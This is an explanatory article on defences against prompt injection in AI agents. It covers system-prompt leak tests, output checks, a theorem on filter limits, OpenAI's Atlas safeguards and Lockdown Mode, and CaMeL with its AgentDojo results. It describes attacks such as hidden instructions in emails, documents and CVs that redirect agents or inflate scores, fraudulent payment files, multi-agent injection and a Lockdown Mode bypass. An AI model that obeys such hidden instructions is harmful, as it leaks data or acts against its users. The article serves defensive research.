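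A short test would have missed most of this. After 25 rounds, none of the defences had failed completely. The defence with security rules at both ends of the prompt had leaked something in 0.4% of attacks, with a worst score of 0.05. By round 277, its leak rate was 3.8% and its worst score was 0.95. Scores typically stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so low early scores did not show that a defence would last.

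The output check is ordinary application code that compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks the reply if it contains matching text. Deep and colleagues ran it three times for 500 rounds each and found no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They also found no leaks in three runs of all the defences combined. When they removed the output check from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.10, too low for the leaked text to include even one complete secret. The other defences were therefore much better together than separately, at least over 500 rounds.

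The researchers also tested undefended chatbots with their normal safety settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 each revealed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, when it revealed all three secrets in one reply. Deep and colleagues attribute the delay to Claude's greater resistance. But each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may also have been a weaker or less willing attacker. Using the same attacker against all three would have distinguished between these explanations.

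### Why a known secret is easier to check for

The application has its own access token, so it can search a reply for that exact string, and the result doesn't depend on how the attacker phrased the request. False alarms are rare because a harmless reply will practically never contain a random 20-character token by chance. An input detector has no such string to look for. People can phrase a malicious request in endless ways, and the same words can be harmless from a manager and an attack from a stranger.

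However, the perfect result is partly due to how the study counted leaks. The output check and the scoring both looked for exact text, so if a reply disclosed a secret in an altered form, the check would let it through and the scoring would record no leak. A count of zero therefore means that no secret appeared in its original form, which the check is designed to ensure. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding a second check that considers meaning, though this would bring back the uncertainty of a trained detector. Six of the paper's seven authors also work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's products.

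Even a perfect check for known secrets would cover only some of the harm an injection can do. The check needs a list of what to protect, but EchoLeak could have exposed any document that Copilot retrieved. A company could not block every phrase in its internal documents without making the assistant useless to the employees who are entitled to read them. If the recruiters' application gives out a candidate's home address, that may be a leak or a correct answer, depending on who asked.

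The check also examines only the reply. It would not stop an agent from deleting files, paying a fraudster or recommending an unsuitable candidate, because none of these requires a secret to appear in the text. If an agent can send email or open web addresses, the application has to check those messages and addresses too. For credentials, a simpler solution, which Deep and colleagues also recommend, is to keep them out of the prompt and let a separate service use them on the model's behalf, so that the model has no credentials to reveal.

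### A theorem about prompt filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no fast filter is good enough. Their main theorem applies to any source of innocent prompts, G, that produces enough different prompts. For each such G, there is a model M′ and a source of adversarial prompts, G′, that takes about as long to run as G. Prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output, and no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish them from prompts from G.

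In terms of error rates, this means that for any such filter

`recall ≈ false-positive rate`

A filter that flagged 90% of the adversarial prompts would also flag about 90% of the benign ones. Its AUC would be about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. More training data or a different threshold would not help.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can create these puzzles quickly, but nobody can solve them without a certain amount of computation, even by using many computers at once. Cryptographers have proposed several and generally believe that they work, but their security depends on unproven assumptions about which calculations are hard. The theorem also relies on the filter having less computing time than the model, which is realistic because companies choose small detectors that run faster than the models they protect. The theorem does not apply to a filter that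 can do as much computation as the model, though Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with a trustworthy filter that powerful would still need the untrusted model.

The theorem has little direct bearing on ordinary attacks. It shows that some models exist that no fast filter can protect, but it doesn't show that Gemini or Claude is one of them. The researchers concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem also concerns prompts that elicit harmful output, which is closer to jailbreaking than to injection. Most injections in emails and on web pages are written in plain language, which a filter can also read. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a detector such as Prompt Guard 2 to miss any particular share of them.

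The result means that nobody can build a fast filter that will protect every possible model, so a vendor's evidence has to come from tests on particular models and attacks. Ball and colleagues also conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people considered theoretical before thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't show that attackers can use it against current models.

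A companion theorem covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model itself. It concerns outputs whose harm is hard to judge, so it does not conflict with the success of the check for known secrets. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. A program could find an access token in that plan by comparing strings, but to find the discrimination it would have to work out the effects of following the advice.

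## OpenAI's agents and CaMeL, which limit what a deceived model can do

A developer who expects some injections to get past every filter can still limit what a deceived model can do. OpenAI reasons this way about its own agents. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

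ChatGPT Atlas, launched in October 2025, is a browser with an agent that can click and type on websites as the user would. Fortune (2025) reported that after the launch, several researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent. OpenAI also trained a language model to attack the agent. The model drafts an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the draft. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's CEO a resignation letter instead.

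OpenAI retrained the agent on attacks like this, much as Google does with Gemini, but published no success rates from before or after the retraining. In September 2026, OpenAI described its model GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why OpenAI doubts filters

Early injections were often blunt orders on a web page, which newer models are less likely to follow. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates someone with a plausible story. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that looked like a colleague's routine follow-up about a reorganisation. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails.

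Many security vendors recommend "AI firewalling", which puts a classifier between the agent and outside content. OpenAI says these systems don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because spotting one becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. For example, an email telling the accounts department that a supplier has changed banks could have the same wording whether or not it is true. A careful clerk would check by phoning the supplier, which a classifier with only the email cannot do.

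OpenAI gives no detection rates to support this, but the detectors in *WAInjectBench* missed nearly all the web attacks that contained no explicit instruction. However, nearly all the injections in BrowseSafe++ were explicit commands, which a filter has a good chance of catching. A filter could therefore remove most injections and still miss the most effective ones.

The comparison with lie detection is also slightly overstated. An email with instructions for an assistant to send files to an outside address is suspicious even if every statement in it is true. An inspector with access to the user's request can check whether those instructions are related to it.

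OpenAI would rather treat an agent like a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds. The cap still works when the worker believes the lie. OpenAI combines this idea with source-sink analysis, in which an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (an action that is dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party). An application that reads the open web has little control over its sources, so OpenAI puts many of its safeguards at the sinks.

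### Link checks, confirmations and Lockdown Mode

Most attacks that OpenAI sees on ChatGPT try to make it pass on secrets from a conversation, and the company says the model usually refuses. For cases when the model doesn't refuse, OpenAI built Safe Url, which detects when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to proceed.

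OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how this works for web addresses, which can carry data out as they did in the Copilot leak. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records the addresses it finds on the public web. An agent may load an address if that exact address is in the record. Otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. An address with a candidate's phone number added to the end would almost certainly be missing from the record, because it did not exist before the attack.

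OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites instead, but a trusted site can redirect the agent to an untrusted one. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people might learn to click through them. That problem affects any safeguard that relies on the user's approval, including the confirmations OpenAI's agents request before buying something or sending an email. OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need and to give it narrow tasks.

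The most restrictive safeguard is Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare plans. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts. The mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files and restricts images in its answers.

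According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent, and administrators of company workspaces still decide which connected apps to allow. The setting also blocks some useful work. A recruiter, for example, can't use an agent to book interviews. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. It puts an "Elevated Risk" label on features that stay on, such as Codex's network access, to warn users about risks that the industry has not fully solved.

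In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security firm Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode. OpenAI then patched the gap. The ReLeak attacks on Copilot exploited a similar one.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

OpenAI's safeguards surround an agent that reads hostile text and also chooses what to do next. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), gives these jobs to separate models. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, the dual-LLM pattern. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, CaMeL has four parts:

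- The planner, or "privileged" model, reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the emails, web pages or files that the program will handle.
- The reader, or "quarantined" model, reads that untrusted text and extracts information from it, such as a name or a date. It has no tools.
- The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and keeps track of which values came from which others.
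- Policies are short functions, written in advance, that the interpreter runs before a tool call. Each one examines the labels on the call's inputs and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a recruiter tells an assistant to find the hiring manager's address in the latest email about a sales vacancy and send her the shortlist. In simplified form, the planner might write:

```
email = find_latest_email("sales vacancy")
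address = ask_reader("What is the hiring manager's address?", email)
shortlist = open_file("shortlist.docx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=shortlist)
```

The planner wrote all four lines before anything opened the email. Suppose the email came from a stranger and contains an instruction to delete the recruiter's files. Even if the instruction fully deceives the reader, the reader can only return a value for `address`, and the program has no line that deletes anything. The worst result is a nonsensical address and a failed task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a computer-checked analysis of this design, which confirms that an injection cannot add a tool call.

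A cleverer attacker would simply supply a false address. The program would then do exactly what the recruiter asked, but with the wrong value, and separating the two models does nothing to prevent that. This is why CaMeL adds labels and policies. The shortlist's label might name the recruiter and the hiring manager as its permitted readers, and a policy for `send_email` could be:

`allow only if every recipient ∈ readers(attachment)`

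The stranger is not on the list, so the interpreter blocks the file from being sent. If the email is genuine and gives the manager's work address, the interpreter sends the message. But if she is travelling and has asked for the shortlist at her private address, the interpreter blocks that too, because the rule treats an unusual but honest request the same as an attack.

Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a stricter policy, which forbids sending a direct message to any recipient whose address came from the reader. That rule would block a message to the false address, but it would also reject the recruiter's request even when the email is harmless.

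### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications for office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attacker goals, such as making the agent send money. Pairing each task with every goal in the same application gives 949 attack cases. The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's goal.

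In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared defences for an agent that used GPT-4o. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used its published figures.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed during attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
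| Removal of tools the task doesn't need | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it lowered the agent's completion rate on tasks without attacks by about 29 percentage points. It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, which raises the cost of each task.

The Sanitizer is a form of inspection. A separate model receives the user's task and each tool result, removes anything that looks like an injection, and passes on the rest. As with CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against it, and it completed far more tasks. But the Sanitizer had to recognise each attack on a fixed list, and a new attack could fool it. CaMeL's resistance follows largely from its design, since no wording can add a step to a finished program.

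Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves say that AgentDojo's attacks are weak and that simple defences score perfectly on it. On another benchmark, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded against the Sanitizer, though the researchers attribute this partly to a scoring rule that counts some harmless actions as successful attacks.

In later experiments, very few attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the number of tasks it completed varied. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter against 629 attacks. None succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The competing system that *SecureClaw* introduces completed 59. In tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL completed 49 using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

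The lost tasks have two main causes. One is that the planner must write the whole program before it sees any data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that this caused most of the failures in their tests. An ordinary agent can fetch another document if an email it opens shows that one is needed, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner included that step in the program. In some runs, a tool returned data for the wrong dates or the wrong machine, and the program continued with the wrong data.

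CaMeL reduces task completion less when the planner is better. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Those tests had no policies switched on, so they measure only the effect of separating the planner from the reader.

The policies are the other cause. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks using GPT-5.2. It completed 66.7% of the runs without policies and 37.5% with them. In the tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL and their own extension of it each blocked 17 of the 97 tasks. Those tests contained no injections, so all 17 were false alarms. Policies can block legitimate tasks as a detector can, even though they don't try to recognise attacks.

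Garby and colleagues also found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a program for the user's task. If the user asks for a summary of recent payments, for example, the program contains no line that sends money. Separating the planner from the reader should therefore defeat about two-thirds of these attacks without any policies. A company could use the separation alone for low-risk work and add policies only to the tools that move money or confidential data.

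The benefit also depends on how vulnerable the undefended model is. In a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against an undefended GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 against GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 still needs protection, because BrowseSafe-Adapt's revised attacks hijacked it in most tasks.

### Repairs and successors in 2026

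CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. One queried a database of job applicants, another sent notifications and the third coordinated them. The coordinator pasted text from the database into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted instructions. An injection in the database could therefore make the notification agent email the applicants' data to a stranger.

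Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, works much like a parameterised query. The coordinator sends a trusted instruction and puts any outside data in separate variables that the receiving planner cannot read, and the interpreter enforces the separation. When each agent ran CaMeL individually, 0.5% of attacks still succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 0.4% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed slightly fewer tasks than individual CaMeL, averaging 3.2 points lower in the maintenance benchmark.

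CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the planner's program before it runs. If the program would break a rule, CaMeLoT sends it back to the planner for revision with an explanation of the problem, so the agent doesn't have to stop partway through a task. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring a security team to approve any decision to disconnect a computer. CaMeL still enforces rules that depend on facts known only later, such as who currently has access to a file.

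*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the separation to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It restricts how the planner may call the reader and adds redundancy to the reader's work, but it does not attempt policies for these agents.

Garby and colleagues found several places where CaMeL tracks data less carefully than its policies require. For example, some values that depend on a secret don't get a secret label. They built an agent, Randori, on an interpreter whose data tracking they proved sound with a proof checker. Its planner can "endorse" a piece of outside data in advance, which lets the program use that data in a sensitive action. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies turned on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

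### What is left for inspection

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but also could not do the task when the file was genuine. Garby and colleagues write that the agent would have to judge whether the file's language was "suspicious", which is what a detector does. An attack of the same kind succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation, and CaMeL's developers placed it outside the threats the system is meant to stop.

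This case contradicts the idea that limits on actions make inspection unnecessary. The table compares the two approaches on four kinds of harm.

| What the hostile text tries to do | CaMeL with policies | A detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete files during an unrelated task | Stops it, whatever the wording | Stops it if it recognises the text |
| Send the shortlist to a stranger | Stops it if a policy covers the file's readers | Stops it if it recognises the text |
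| Redirect a payment described in a file | Stops it only by refusing all such payments | Might stop it, but the text may look like any other invoice |
| Raise a candidate's score | Does not stop it | Might stop it, especially if the text is hidden |

The last row is the earlier CV example. If the recruiter asks for a score, the planner writes a program that passes each CV to the reader and displays the number it returns. An instruction hidden in a CV could make the reader return a high number. The program would still have followed its plan and broken no policy, because the recruiter asked for a score, but the recruiter may then interview the wrong person. A hidden instruction can cause a false summary in the same way. OpenAI acknowledges that Lockdown Mode has this limit, since an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer.

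An inspector can help here because it examines the text itself. For example, it could flag a CV that contains hidden text. For the payment, checking the account number against the supplier's earlier invoices would probably work better than judging the wording. That check is also a form of inspection, but it relies on the company's records.

CaMeL also has trouble with open-ended tasks. A recruiter who tells an agent to deal with the morning's email wants it to decide what to do after reading the messages, but CaMeL's planner can't see them and so can't plan much in advance. When CaMeL's task was to follow the instructions in a file, Garby and colleagues saw the planner write a loop that let the file's text choose which tools to use. Two attacks succeeded this way with policies switched off. For such tasks, a developer may have to use an ordinary agent with a detector, few permissions and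 confirmations for anything serious.

Somebody also has to write the policies. A bank may know precisely who can receive a payment, but few offices keep an accurate list of who may read each document. The interpreter blocks legitimate requests if the list is too short, and employees will press for exceptions, while a list that is too long lets data leak. A company can install a detector while it is still working out its permissions, because a detector doesn't need such a list.

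Inspection could also help a person decide on those exceptions. CaMeL refuses to send the shortlist to an address that is not on the list, whether it is the manager's private account or a thief's, so the recruiter can't tell from the refusal which it is. If a detector has flagged the email that supplied the address, the recruiter has a good reason to phone the manager before approving it. The absence of a flag should count for much less, because the attacks most likely to get that far read like ordinary business.
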